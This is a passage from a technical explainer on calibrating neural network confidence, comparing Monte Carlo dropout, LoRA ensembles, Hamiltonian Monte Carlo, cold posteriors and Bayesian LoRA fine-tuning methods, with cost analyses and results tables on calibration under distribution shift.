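Learning the dropout rate from the data answers part of the objection. *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) describes one such method, Concrete Dropout, which optimises the rate during training. But Verdoja and Kyrki note that developers usually fix the rate in advance or try several values. For example, *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) uses a rate of 12.5% because it gave the highest accuracy. Choosing the rate this way does not ensure that the spread of predictions is right.

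The choice of dropout rate can matter a lot. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019), a rate of 10% worked best on CIFAR-10 but performed badly on ImageNet, where the researchers used 5%. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues consider dropout with an untuned rate more plausible as an ensemble of networks that share weights. Dropout may still improve predictions, but on that view the Bayesian theory gives little assurance that confidence will fall by the right amount on unfamiliar inputs.

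### Ensembles of large pre-trained models

Deep ensembles normally train each member from different random starting weights, but few developers can afford to pre-train a large model five times. They usually fine-tune several copies of one set of pre-trained weights, called a checkpoint, so the members may hardly differ after fine-tuning. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that this is why ensembles of fine-tuned language models brought no benefit in their tests.

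Storage is another obstacle. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, used LLaMA-13b, an older language model that takes up 25 GB. Five full copies would need 125 GB. They instead kept one frozen copy and trained five low-rank adapters, so that member $m$ computes with

$$W_m = W + B_m A_m.$$

Each adapter takes only 30 MB. Every $B_m$ starts at zero, so all members initially make the same predictions as the pre-trained model. They diverge because each $A_m$ starts from different random numbers and each member is trained on the examples in a different order. In a test on CommonsenseQA, either source of randomness alone was enough for the ensemble to help, but the order of the examples contributed more.

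The ensembles were usually more accurate and better calibrated than single adapters. Monte Carlo dropout with five passes brought only a marginal improvement. But the ensembles' calibration error remained large on several datasets:

| Dataset | Training questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 83% | 0.06 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 4,957 | 85% | 0.07 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,249 | 86% | 0.09 |
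| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 69% | 0.19 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 397 | 60% | 0.28 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 411 | 41% | 0.40 |

ECE was highest on the datasets with the fewest training questions, which is consistent with overfitting, though these questions were also harder. If every adapter becomes overconfident in the same wrong answer, averaging their predictions cannot correct this. On the MMLU subjects, ensembling alone did not stop NLL from growing very large during training. Very strong weight decay prevented this, and combining it with an ensemble gave the best NLL. Stopping training early or penalising departures from the pre-trained model's predictions worked less well with ensembling, and could make the members so similar that the ensemble's advantage vanished.

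Wang and colleagues also tested the models on subjects outside the fine-tuning data. The ensembles had better NLL and ECE there, but fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA still made them worse at answering MMLU questions.

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer et al., 2024) found larger benefits with Vision Transformers. It compared 16 adapters with 16 fully fine-tuned copies of the same pre-trained model. The table shows accuracy and ECE on CIFAR-100 and HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions.

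| | CIFAR-100: accuracy, ECE | Skin lesions: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One fully fine-tuned model | 76.6%, 0.145 | 84.1%, 0.139 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 77.1%, 0.055 | 83.7%, 0.099 |
| 16 fully fine-tuned models | 79.8%, 0.100 | 85.8%, 0.105 |
| One LoRA model | 79.6%, 0.014 | 83.2%, 0.085 |
| 16 LoRA models | 82.5%, 0.035 | 88.0%, 0.037 |

On CIFAR-100, a single LoRA model was already well calibrated, and averaging several made the predictions underconfident. Temperature scaling after averaging corrected nearly all of the underconfidence. On the skin photographs, the single model was overconfident, and averaging more than halved its ECE. Much of the advantage over full fine-tuning came from LoRA itself, since one LoRA model had a lower ECE than 16 fully fine-tuned models on both datasets.

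The LoRA members also differed more from one another than the fully fine-tuned ones did. On the skin photographs, their predictions differed more often, and their largest weight changes pointed in almost unrelated directions. The fully fine-tuned models stayed close to their shared checkpoint. Starting from the same checkpoint therefore does not always prevent diversity. The adapters' advantage may not carry over to language models, since the fully fine-tuned ensemble was slightly more accurate in a test on classifying movie reviews.

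The skin results may be too optimistic for a clinic. Mühlematter and colleagues did not group the photographs by patient or lesion before splitting them, so pictures of the same lesion could appear in both the training and test data.

### What the extra predictions cost

Let $C$ be the computation for one full training run, $S$ the storage for one model and $F$ the computation for one prediction. For a LoRA adapter, let $c$ be the training computation and $s$ the storage.

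| | Training | Storage | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with temperature scaling | $C$, plus a quick fit | $S$ | $F$ |
| Deep ensemble of $N$ models | $NC$ | $NS$ | $NF$ |
| Monte Carlo dropout with $N$ passes | $C$ | $S$ | $NF$ |
| Ensemble of $N$ LoRA adapters | $Nc$ | $S + Ns$ | about $NF$ |

For the five LLaMA adapters, $S + Ns$ is 25.15 GB, almost the same as for one model. Monte Carlo dropout adds no storage, and developers can apply it to an existing model that was trained with dropout. Both methods still require repeated predictions.

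Latency, the time a user waits for an answer, depends on the hardware. If one prediction takes time $t$, then $N$ predictions take about $Nt$ in sequence, or little more than $t$ with enough processors to run them in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani note that dropout passes can run in parallel, but the total computation is still $N$ times as large. Sharing the frozen weights can reduce latency in practice. With 16 members and one image at a time, Mühlematter and colleagues' adapters were more than five times faster than separate models and used about a ninth of the memory. Training took about as long for both on a single processor.

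When a language model generates free text, averaging the members' probabilities for each token requires running every member at every step. A 300-token answer from five members takes about 1,500 token predictions instead of 300. Averaging can also change which tokens are generated, so developers have to repeat their accuracy and safety tests, as they would after retraining.

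## Would a full Bayesian posterior solve the problem?

A full Bayesian posterior probably wouldn't solve the problem, at least with the priors that researchers usually choose. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles only approximate an average over the posterior. In 2021, researchers tested whether a closer approximation works better under shift by sampling the posterior of small networks as accurately as they could, which took an enormous amount of computation. The averaged predictions beat a large ensemble on ordinary images, but on corrupted images they were no more accurate than one network trained in the usual way.

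### Bayes' rule for network weights

Let $w$ be a network's weights and $D$ its training data. The prior $p(w)$ is usually a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to all the training labels. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

Ordinary training with weight decay looks for the single setting with the highest posterior density, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The Bayesian model average uses every setting, weighted by the posterior:

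$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s).$$

No formula solves this integral for a neural network, so researchers draw $S$ settings $w_s$ from the posterior and average their predictions.

If two parameter settings fit the training data equally well, their likelihoods are equal, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative probability from the prior. Both therefore still contribute to the averaged prediction, and if they disagree on an unfamiliar input, the averaged confidence falls, as in a deep ensemble.

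*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) argues that modern networks should benefit especially from a full Bayesian posterior, because many different weight settings explain their training data well. But when settings fit the data equally well, their relative posterior probabilities depend on the prior, and this matters a great deal under shift.

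### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the current weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape. The height of the landscape is $U(w) = -\ln p(D \mid w) - \ln p(w)$, so plausible settings lie in the valleys. Each round has four steps:

1. Give the ball a random push, by drawing a momentum $m$ for every weight from a bell curve.
2. Compute the slope of the landscape, update the momentum and move the ball a tiny distance. Repeat this thousands of times.
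3. Compare the total energy, $U(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2$, at the start and the end. Exact motion would conserve it, but finite steps cause errors. If the energy has risen by $\Delta$, accept the new weights with probability $e^{-\Delta}$ and otherwise return to the old ones. If it has not risen, always accept.
4. Record the weights and begin again with a new push.

Researchers discard the early rounds, which still depend on the starting point. In the long run, HMC visits weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability, though no test can prove that a particular run was long enough.

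HMC takes so much computation because each slope calculated in the second step requires a pass through the whole training set. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) applied HMC to a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Each round took 70,248 small moves. Larger moves would have required less computation but been less accurate. When they made the moves 50 times longer, the average chance of accepting the new weights fell from 72% to 12.5%.

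One round took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Collecting 720 samples took more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for an ordinary network and 25,000 for an ensemble of 50 networks. The researchers wanted HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and were not proposing it for practical use.

Newer samplers are faster but still take too much computation for models with billions of weights, so developers of those models have to use less demanding approximations. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) starts its sampler from the members of a deep ensemble and reports large savings in time, but lists large datasets as a remaining limitation. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) compared sampling with variational inference on small networks. Sampling took about 100 times as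 many operations, and its operation count grew considerably faster with the number of weights.

### Better on ordinary images, worse on corrupted ones

The table shows the accuracy that Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues measured on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on versions with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is a less exact sampler that needs less computation because it computes each gradient from a small batch of examples.

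| | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |

On ordinary images, HMC also had the best negative log-likelihood (NLL). Its expected calibration error (ECE) was lower than the single network's but comparable to the ensemble's, and its predictions were somewhat underconfident. On corrupted images, its NLL was generally poor, and its ECE was better than the other methods' for some corruptions and worse for others.

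HMC did have some of the benefits expected of a Bayesian posterior. Individual sampled networks were often overconfident, with one giving the true class a probability near 1 and another near 0, but their average was well calibrated on ordinary images. Confidence also tended to be lower on images from outside the ten classes. When used to distinguish photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, HMC's confidence had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the ensemble and 0.99 for a specialised detector.

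### Weights that the training data leave undetermined

The HMC average failed badly on some corrupted images. With the strongest pixelation, it classified 44% of images correctly, compared with 69% for the single network, although people could still recognise the objects. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to weights that don't affect the training predictions.

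The simplest case is an input feature that is always zero in training. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black and have the value zero. The first layer multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, so the weight of a corner pixel never changes a training prediction, and the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, Bayes' rule gives

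$$p(w_i \mid D) = p(w_i).$$

The weight's posterior stays equal to its prior however many digits the network is trained on. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and noise gives the pixel a value of 3 in a test image. The pixel then adds $3w_i$ to the score, and this term has a variance of $3^2 \times 1 = 9$. The MAP estimate sets $w_i$ to zero, where the prior is highest, so the pixel adds nothing.

Features that vary can cause the same problem if they always vary together. If two pixels are equal in every training image, the data can determine $w_1 + w_2$ but not $w_1 - w_2$, so $w_1 - w_2$ stays random and affects the prediction for any test image in which the pixels differ. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed linear relation between features. They extend the proof to convolutional networks, where the relation must hold within the small patches that the first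 layer processes.

To check the explanation, they added noise to MNIST digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. This badly damaged the Bayesian average but barely affected the MAP network. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust. The explanation also fits the success of deep ensembles, because each member is close to a MAP estimate.

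### When the answer changes as well as the confidence

In a linear model, the extra noise only lowers confidence, which is desirable for an unfamiliar input. Suppose the familiar features put the first of two classes ahead by 2 in the logits, which gives a confidence of 0.88. Averaging over added noise with variance 9 reduces that confidence to 0.72. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, it can't bring the average below 0.5, so the model keeps its answer.

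A network with hidden layers behaves differently. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so positive and negative noise no longer cancel. A unit that would otherwise receive an input of zero now has an average output of

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, 3w)] = \frac{3}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.2.$$

Suppose ten such units, each with its own random weight, add half of their output to the second class's logit. Together they add about 6 on average, which is enough to overturn the lead of 2 in most sampled networks. The Bayesian average then picks the second class with confidence close to 0.9. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove a more general result for ReLU networks. Under some technical conditions, if the formerly zero feature becomes large enough, each sampled network's predicted class depends only on its weights, not on the rest of the image.

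For a small convolutional network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian model average had better ECE and NLL than a single MAP network on average. But under strong corruption it was much worse than an ensemble of ten networks on both measures, and under the strongest pixelation and one type of noise it was also worse than the single network.

Small training sets make the problem worse because more combinations of features happen to be constant. With 50 MNIST training images, the Bayesian average classified 53% of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with 66% for the MAP network. With 1,000 images, both reached 90%. The problem may also affect large models fine-tuned on a few hundred examples, although these experiments used small networks trained from scratch.

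### Priors that take the inputs into account

A prior with heavier tails, which allows occasional large weights, did not solve the problem. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) repeats this verdict five years later. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues instead proposed a prior for the first layer, called EmpCov, that depends on how the training inputs vary:

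$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. If the training inputs never vary along a direction, the prior variance in that direction is only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the noise variance in the earlier example falls from 9 to 0.09.

For a convolutional network on MNIST digits with Gaussian noise, the new prior raised accuracy from 33% to 58%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian network with this prior was the only Bayesian version that consistently matched deep ensembles on ECE and NLL. The prior helped little with fog or extra brightness on MNIST, which shift the average pixel value, and the Bayesian average still did worse than the MAP network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

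EmpCov also failed to help when a misleading feature varied a lot in training. In one experiment, ten altered pixels encoded the digit in the training images but not in the test images. A fully connected network classified 91% of test digits correctly with the standard prior and 87% with EmpCov, which allows large weights on pixels that vary a lot.

Ignoring a new feature is sensible if the feature is noise, but it could also be a sign of a disease that was absent from the training scans. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead lets the prior depend on the test input, so that uncertainty grows far from the training data. It reports better accuracy and calibration than existing methods under covariate shift.

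### The dispute over cold posteriors

Some researchers doubt that the Bayesian posterior is the right target even without a shift. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sharpened it with a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}.$$

This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, whereas temperature scaling acts on the logits. Setting $T = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior, and a lower value gives a "cold" one. For example, if two weight settings have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, $T = 0.1$ changes them to 0.98 and 0.02. Cooling to 0.1 is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and narrowing the prior.

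Wenzel and colleagues tested a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a text network on movie reviews. With the full Bayesian posterior ($T = 1$), both networks predicted worse than they did with ordinary training. Lowering $T$ improved their predictions, and on CIFAR-10 it improved the Brier score and ECE as well as accuracy. This is awkward for the Bayesian approach, because setting $T = 0.1$, for example, amounts to counting the same evidence ten times, which should not help if the prior and likelihood are right.

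Their checks suggested that inaccurate sampling was not the cause, so they suspected the prior. Networks drawn at random from it assigned most CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found another cause when they reran the CIFAR-10 code with and without data augmentation, the practice of randomly flipping and cropping training images:

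| | Accuracy at $T = 1$ | Accuracy at $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Without augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% |

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, explain how augmentation makes labels count as weaker evidence than they should. If the sampler picks one of $K$ altered copies of an image at each step, each copy's likelihood is in effect raised to the power $1/K$. Cooling strengthens the evidence again, but cooling all the way to $T = 1/K$ would overcount it if the copies were nearly identical.

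They also argue that the standard likelihood allows for more label noise than carefully labelled datasets contain. If all sets of probabilities for 100 classes are equally plausible at first, one observed label raises the expected probability of that class to only 2/101, or about 2%. Cooling the likelihood to $T = 0.01$ counts the label 100 times and raises the probability to 50.5%. A real network's prior is not uniform, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. When the researchers used a prior that favours confident predictions on the training images, a ResNet trained with augmentation did nearly as well at $T = 1$ as at any colder temperature, whereas the best temperature with the standard model was 0.001.

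On this view, Bayes' rule is sound and the fault lies in the prior and likelihood. But Izmailov and Wilson co-wrote both replies, and other researchers are less sure that augmentation fully explains the cold posterior effect. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that the effect persists with a likelihood designed to account for augmentation. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats cold posteriors as a challenge to both sampling methods and priors. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that cooling also helps Bayesian agents that learn to play simple video games.

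Cooling can help under distribution shift too. In the zero-feature example, it reduces the variance of the undetermined weight from 1 to $T$, so at $T = 0.01$ the added noise has variance 0.09 instead of 9. Cooling the likelihood alone would not help here, because the weight would still follow its prior. In the first HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues found that $T = 0.001$ made the Bayesian average about as robust to Gaussian noise on MNIST digits as ordinary training. But in their later study of covariate shift, a temperature of 0.01 helped with some types of noise, reduced accuracy on MNIST digits with added brightness or stripes, and made little difference on average.

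## How does Bayesian fine-tuning of a large model work?

Bayesian fine-tuning keeps a large model's pre-trained weights fixed and approximates a posterior only over the weights that fine-tuning adds, usually a LoRA adapter. Developers then average the model's predictions across several adapters drawn from that posterior. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) argue that Bayesian methods should help more in fine-tuning than in pre-training, partly because small fine-tuning datasets leave more doubt about the right weights.

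### Why a posterior over an adapter is feasible

For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, a rank-8 adapter cuts the number of trained weights from about 16.8 million to 65,536. It shrinks a Gaussian posterior by a far larger factor, because the covariance matrix over $n$ weights has $n(n+1)/2$ distinct entries, with a variance for each weight and a covariance for each pair. At four bytes per entry, this matrix takes about 563 terabytes for the full layer and 8.6 gigabytes for the adapter.

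Even 8.6 gigabytes is too much for a single layer, because the model has many layers. According to Yang and colleagues, a rank-8 adapter for the whole of Llama-2-7B has about 6 million weights, so its full covariance matrix would again take many terabytes. Researchers therefore simplify further, for example by treating the weights as independent, which leaves one variance per weight.

Restricting the posterior to the adapter leaves out all uncertainty about the frozen weights. If $W_0$ stands for those weights and $\Delta_s$ for a sampled adapter, the averaged prediction is

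$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, W_0, \Delta_s).$$

Every term uses the same $W_0$. If the model learned something false about chemistry in pre-training, and the fine-tuning data don't cover it, all the sampled adapters will probably give the same wrong answer with similar confidence.

### Laplace, variational inference and SWAG

The Laplace approximation starts from trained weights $\hat\theta$ and measures how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move away from them. It then fits a Gaussian to this curvature:

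$$q(\theta) = \mathcal{N}\bigl(\hat\theta,\ (H + \lambda I)^{-1}\bigr).$$

Here $H$ is the curvature of the loss, and $\lambda$ is the prior precision, which is one divided by the prior variance. With $\lambda = 1$, a direction with a curvature of 99 gets a variance of 0.01. A direction that doesn't affect the training loss has zero curvature and keeps the prior variance of 1.

Undetermined directions like this damaged the full Bayesian average on corrupted images. The Laplace approximation limits the damage because developers usually combine it with a linear approximation of the model, in which the logits change in proportion to the weights. The logits then also follow a Gaussian, centred on the trained model's logits, with covariance

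$$\Lambda(x) = J(x)\,(H+\lambda I)^{-1}J(x)^\top,$$

where $J(x)$ measures how strongly each weight affects each logit for input $x$. As in any linear model with two classes, this noise lowers the confidence without changing the answer. Suppose the top class leads by 4 on two questions, which gives a confidence of 0.98 for both. If the lead has a variance of 1 on a familiar question and 9 on an unfamiliar one, averaging lowers the confidence to about 0.97 and 0.87.

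Variational inference, the method behind the Bayesian reading of Monte Carlo dropout, can also learn a separate spread for each weight during training. Each weight gets a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and at each step training uses $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise. For a prior centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, the penalty for departing from the prior is, for one weight and up to a constant,

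$$\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \ln\sigma.$$

On its own, this penalty is lowest at $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = \sigma_p$. Fitting the training data reduces $\sigma$ below $\sigma_p$ for weights where noise would make the predictions much worse, and leaves it large where noise would worsen them only slightly.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights that a model passes through during training. After the model has mostly converged, developers keep training it at a fairly high learning rate and save the weights at regular intervals. They calculate the Gaussian's mean and variances from the saved weights, and use some of the latest copies to estimate which weights vary together. This needs only some extra training, but the Gaussian's spread depends on the learning rate as well as on the data.

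All three methods have last-layer forms, which treat only the final layer's weights as random. Laplace needs the curvature for that layer alone, variational inference learns standard deviations only there, and SWAG saves only that layer's weights. If $\phi(x)$ are the features entering the layer and $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance of the weights for class $k$, the variance of that class's logit is exactly $\phi(x)^\top \Sigma_k\, \phi(x)$. The rest of the network runs only once per input. However, these forms ignore uncertainty about how the earlier layers should compute the features.

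### Learning the spread during fine-tuning

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, apply variational inference to one of the two adapter matrices. They make $A$ random and leave $B$ as an ordinary trained matrix:

$$W = W_0 + B(M + \Omega \circ E).$$

$M$ contains the means of the entries of $A$, $\Omega$ contains their standard deviations, $E$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. BLoB learns $\Omega$ together with $M$ and $B$ during training, so it cannot add uncertainty to an adapter that has already been trained.

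If $B$ were also random, multiplying two noisy matrices would make early predictions fluctuate, and averaging out the fluctuations would take an impractical number of samples. Keeping $B$ deterministic also halves the memory BLoB needs for standard deviations. But it restricts the uncertainty, because in a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, the 32,768 random entries of $A$ can move the 16.8 million weights in at most 32,768 independent directions.

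The main tests used Llama-2-7B, an older language model, with ten samples per prediction. On ARC-Challenge, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.290 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.096 with BLoB. Using only the mean weights $M$, without sampling, gave 0.206. Training with noise therefore produced part of the improvement, and averaging the samples produced the rest. The mean weights were slightly more accurate, at 70.8% compared with 68.8% for the averaged predictions.

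BLoB adds about 1.6 million parameters to a LoRA adapter for the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, reduce this to 912 with a method called ScalaBL. They insert a short random vector between $B$ and $A$:

$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s_\mu + s_\sigma \circ \epsilon)\,A.$$

A rank-8 adapter is a sum of eight matrices, each the product of a column of $B$ and a row of $A$. ScalaBL makes only the scale of each matrix random, so each adapted layer has eight random numbers. Variational inference learns their means $s_\mu$ and standard deviations $s_\sigma$, which adds 16 parameters in each of the 57 adapted layers. Like BLoB, ScalaBL has to be part of fine-tuning from the start.

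ScalaBL did almost as well as BLoB with far fewer random numbers. On ARC-Challenge, ECE was 0.101 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.040 with BLoB and 0.050 with ScalaBL. On the medium-sized version of WinoGrande, which asks which of two options fits a gap in a sentence, ECE was 0.161 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.051 with BLoB and 0.036 with ScalaBL. Prediction takes as long with ScalaBL as with BLoB.

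ScalaBL's advantage shrank when Samplawski and colleagues tuned a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, which was much better calibrated after ordinary fine-tuning. On OpenBookQA, its ECE was 0.022 without ScalaBL and 0.023 with it. On the small version of WinoGrande, ScalaBL lowered ECE only from 0.129 to 0.109. An ensemble of three ordinary adapters was often the best method at this size.

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, make both $A$ and $B$ random. They generate each from a small random matrix $U$, which was 9 × 9 in their main tests. For $A$, the rule is

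$$A \mid U \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(T_r\, U\, T_c,\ \lambda^2\Sigma_A\bigr).$$

The learned matrices $T_r$ and $T_c$ expand $U$ to the size of $A$. In this formula, $\lambda$ is a learned number that scales the remaining noise, not a prior precision. $B$ follows the same rule with its own $U$. A Gaussian may be too simple for the posterior of $U$, so Lin and colleagues pass Gaussian noise through a normalizing flow, an invertible function learned in training. The flow raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 79.0% to 81.6% but barely changed ECE (0.058 to 0.057).

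Variational training sets the spread of $U$ and the value of $\lambda$, so this method cannot start from a finished adapter either. It adds about 420,000 parameters and makes fine-tuning take about 1.2 times as long. Predictions with four samples take 2.8 times as long as with ordinary LoRA.

Lin and colleagues report reductions of up to 84% in ECE and 76% in negative log-likelihood (NLL). The largest ECE reduction was on the small version of WinoGrande, where ECE fell from 0.308 to 0.049 with Llama-2-7B. On OpenBookQA it fell from 0.098 to 0.057, and on ARC-Challenge from 0.261 to 0.092, though temperature scaling reached 0.046 there. The largest NLL reduction was on maths problems that Qwen2.5-14B solved step by step, where NLL fell from 2.165 to 0.513 and ECE from 0.122 to 0.058.

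Some of the improvement with Llama may come from label smoothing, which Lin and colleagues used in training and which can reduce overconfidence by itself. Their ordinary fine-tuning baseline may not have used it, since its figures match those that Yang and colleagues had published, and Yang and colleagues do not list label smoothing among their settings. However, a version of Bayesian-LoRA with almost no randomness had an ECE of 0.098 on OpenBookQA, the same as ordinary fine-tuning. If that version also used label smoothing, most of the improvement came from the randomness.

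### Adding the spread after fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, applies the Laplace approximation to an already trained adapter without changing the trained weights. It treats both $A$ and $B$ as random in every adapted layer, or only in the output layer in its last-layer form. The curvature sets the relative spread in each direction, and $\lambda$ controls the distribution's overall width.

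The method stores an approximation of each layer's curvature as two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from its gradients. For a rank-8 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, one of these is 8 × 8, but the other is 4,096 × 4,096, as large as the weight matrix that LoRA avoids training. The method therefore compresses the larger matrix while computing it. A simpler version that treats all the weights as independent did not consistently improve calibration, so the correlations between weights seem to matter.

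Developers can choose $\lambda$ without a validation set by maximizing an estimate of how probable the training labels are under the prior. With this choice, Llama-2-7B's ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.021 on the small version of WinoGrande and from 0.161 to 0.064 on OpenBookQA. The last-layer form lowered it only to 0.228 and 0.158.

Computing the curvature added 1–5% to the memory needed for fine-tuning. Prediction is more demanding because it requires the gradients of the logits for every new input. Lin and colleagues found that prediction took 4.4 times as long as with ordinary LoRA. Samplawski and colleagues could not run the method on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, because it needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on their graphics processor.

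Training-Free Bayesianization needs no gradients at all. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, also start from a trained adapter, and add noise to $A$ whose overall size depends on one number, $\sigma_q$. They first factor $B$ as $U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular and have length one. They then scale the noise so that the weights become

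$$W = W_0 + BA + \sigma_q\, U E.$$

The noise therefore has the same size in every direction that $B$ can reach, whatever the scale of $B$. Shi and colleagues search for the largest $\sigma_q$ that changes the NLL on 500 training examples by no more than about 0.3%. The search takes at most five rounds, and they use the same value for every layer. They note that 0.3% is not the best limit for every adapter, since a higher limit can work for an overfitted one.

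Under certain conditions, this search provably has the same solution as a form of variational inference. The prior in that proof is centred on the trained weights, so it depends on the data, whereas a prior normally represents a belief held before seeing the data.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the noise lowered ECE from 0.164 to 0.116 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.098 to 0.072 on OpenBookQA. Adding it to BLoB's mean weights helped more, lowering ECE on OpenBookQA from 0.064 to 0.027. The search saves time only for developers who already have an adapter. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the search took 1,452 seconds, while BLoB took 7,251. But training the ordinary adapter first took 6,489 seconds, which brings the total to 7,941 seconds.

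With these two methods, Bayesian fine-tuning resembles post-hoc calibration. Both methods start from a finished model, and fitting them mostly means choosing one number, $\lambda$ or $\sigma_q$, much as temperature scaling involves choosing $T$. Unlike a single temperature, noise in the weights lowers confidence more on inputs where small weight changes have a large effect. This requires access to the weights and more computation for every prediction.

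### Results under distribution shift

Yang and colleagues also introduced a test of these methods under distribution shift that later papers copied. They fine-tuned a model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on similar questions in ARC and harder subjects from MMLU. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) object in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* that fine-tuning barely improves accuracy on most of the datasets used in this line of work.

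Three of the papers used college chemistry as one of the harder subjects. The table shows ECE after ordinary fine-tuning and then with the Bayesian method.

| | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | College chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLoB, Llama-2-7B | 0.126 → 0.038 | 0.222 → 0.096 | 0.217 → 0.098 |
| ScalaBL, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.064 → 0.024 | 0.077 → 0.044 | 0.233 → 0.169 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.098 → 0.072 | 0.145 → 0.065 | 0.325 → 0.146 |

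Every method improved calibration on all three datasets, but on chemistry the error was still between 0.098 and 0.169. The chemistry test has only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little. The rows are also hard to compare because the base models differ.

On college physics, BLoB lowered ECE from 0.296 to 0.183, but an ensemble of three ordinary adapters reached 0.175 and Laplace-LoRA reached 0.139. With BLoB, the model answered only 32% of these questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing. When accuracy is this low, a method can get a low ECE just by lowering the model's confidence towards 0.25 on every question.

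The result of Training-Free Bayesianization also depended heavily on whether the adapter had been trained with weight decay. In tests by Shi and colleagues, ECE on chemistry fell from 0.325 to 0.146 for the adapter trained without weight decay, but only from 0.348 to 0.272 for the one trained with it.

Yang and colleagues used four other subject areas from MMLU, as did Lin and colleagues. Both tested Llama-2-7B, so their results can go in one table. Yang and colleagues fitted the temperature and $\lambda$ on held-out questions from OpenBookQA. All figures are ECE.

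| | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.098 | 0.122 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.284 | 0.232 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.164 | 0.161 | 0.227 | 0.174 |
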